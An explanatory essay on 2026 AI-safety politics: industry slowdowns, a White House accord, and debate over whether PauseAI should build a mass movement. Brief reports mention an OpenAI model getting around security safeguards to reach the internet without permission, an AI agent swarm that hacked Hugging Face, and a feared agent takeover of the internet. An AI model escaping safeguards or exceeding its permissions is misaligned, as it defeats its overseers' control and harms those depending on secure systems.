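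A made-up calculation shows why the 1% argument is only partly right. Suppose one researcher's career removes a ten-thousandth of the risk of human extinction, in a world of 8 billion people. If the risk is 50%, the career saves 400,000 lives in expectation. If the risk is 1%, it saves 8,000, which is still an extraordinary achievement. But because that is fifty times smaller, preventing the misuse of AI, or finding out whether AI systems can suffer, might now be a better use of the same career. The researcher's friends had shown that the danger still deserved some attention, but not that he should be the one to work on it.

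Campaigners can also be right about a danger and still make it worse, a mistake they would miss if they checked only whether the danger was real. Transformer notes that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought fears about AI to a wide audience, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

Each side in these disputes accuses the other of fatalism. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Da Rui and Fournes make a similar claim about the idea that a pause is impossible, and Amodei himself calls pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". A discouraging belief can still be true, so neither side can refute the other by showing that its view hurts morale.

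### Less isolated than "hopeless" suggests

In 2026 some people building advanced AI began to say publicly that it was moving too fast. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, though the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. AI company employees called for "pacing the frontier" in a joint letter of that name, which Amodei linked to in his essay of 12 September.

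Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly through AI systems helping build their successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as the one that hacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating limits on progress among democratic countries and, as far as possible, with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down.

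Both companies have since acted on this to some extent. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model had got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

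On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, though no incident had forced it to. More than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

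Charter 77 never got this much agreement from the government it criticised, but agreement has not yet slowed AI much. Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during its six-week delay. Even a six-week stop by every company in the world would add less than one percentage point to the 27% chance in the three-year example. The delay seems to have cost Anthropic little so far. A longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement.

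The main agreement covering several companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six of them signed on 29 September. It asks for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

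Amodei now wants Congress to make such commitments compulsory. His proposals include a mandatory waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Legislation would also avoid a legal problem, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down might be breaking competition law. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI companies need, signed the accord but still disagrees that the industry should slow down.

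Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing and that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Congress would have to move unusually fast to keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The atomic scientists also had influential support in 1945 and still failed to get international control of atomic weapons. Support from AI companies makes success more plausible, but those companies want to keep building the technology and could withdraw their support if a rival pulled ahead.

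### Should AI safety build a mass movement?

If AI companies can't be relied on to restrain themselves, voters might get politicians to restrain them. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2025 that trying to organise voters into a mass movement would probably do more harm than good. A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, he wrote, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. If people had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, their demand would already be unworkable, and members often see a change of goal as a betrayal. People who joined because of jobs or the environment might also take the movement over.

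Leicht also thinks organising could discredit existing public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He believes they did so partly because opposition to the ban looked spontaneous, and that the ban's supporters could have dismissed this opposition as artificial if AI safety funders had paid to organise it. Protesters who behaved badly would also damage the reputation of researchers and policy groups backed by the same funders. He prefers small organisations that each represent a particular group, such as young people or artists.

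Da Rui and Fournes argue that policy experts can convince politicians without giving them a reason to act. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes say they would drop the demand for a pause if they found a better way to prevent catastrophe, but that a movement needs one clear demand to organise around. PauseAI makes its national groups follow a common charter and can withdraw their right to use its name, to stop others from taking it over. Da Rui and Fournes also want PauseAI to be ready before a crisis, because politicians may only briefly be willing to act.

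PauseAI is still tiny. Its largest protest, which it describes as the largest AI safety protest so far, drew 300 people in London, whereas the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament was attracting tens of thousands within a few years of its founding. Leading the Future, an opposing network of pro-AI political groups, has reported raising more than $75 million.

Leicht's worry about reputation became more concrete in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that political organising could make violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do. It notes that decades of climate campaigning have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. The suggestion is plausible, but one comparison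 is weak evidence for it.

Leicht and PauseAI agree that public opinion can move politicians, but disagree about whether organising it makes it more or less persuasive. The American Nuclear Freeze campaign gives each side some support. Its resolution passed the House of Representatives despite Reagan's claims of foreign involvement, so an accusation of manipulation doesn't always defeat a campaign. But many people who favoured a freeze evidently voted on other issues.

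PauseAI could have the same trouble, since extinction ranks low among people's worries about AI. Alex McCoy, of the political group Humans First, wants AI safety advocates to form alliances with people worried about jobs, surveillance and children. Such alliances would bring in more voters, but also the competing priorities that Leicht warns about.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, told Transformer that he finds hope in how quickly the abolitionists changed public opinion. But Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until twenty years after their committee first met. A movement with only a few years may have to accept something much weaker than a treaty, such as the law Amodei proposes. PauseAI says its supporters would help any serious safety policy, but some might reject a law that lets companies keep building more powerful AI.
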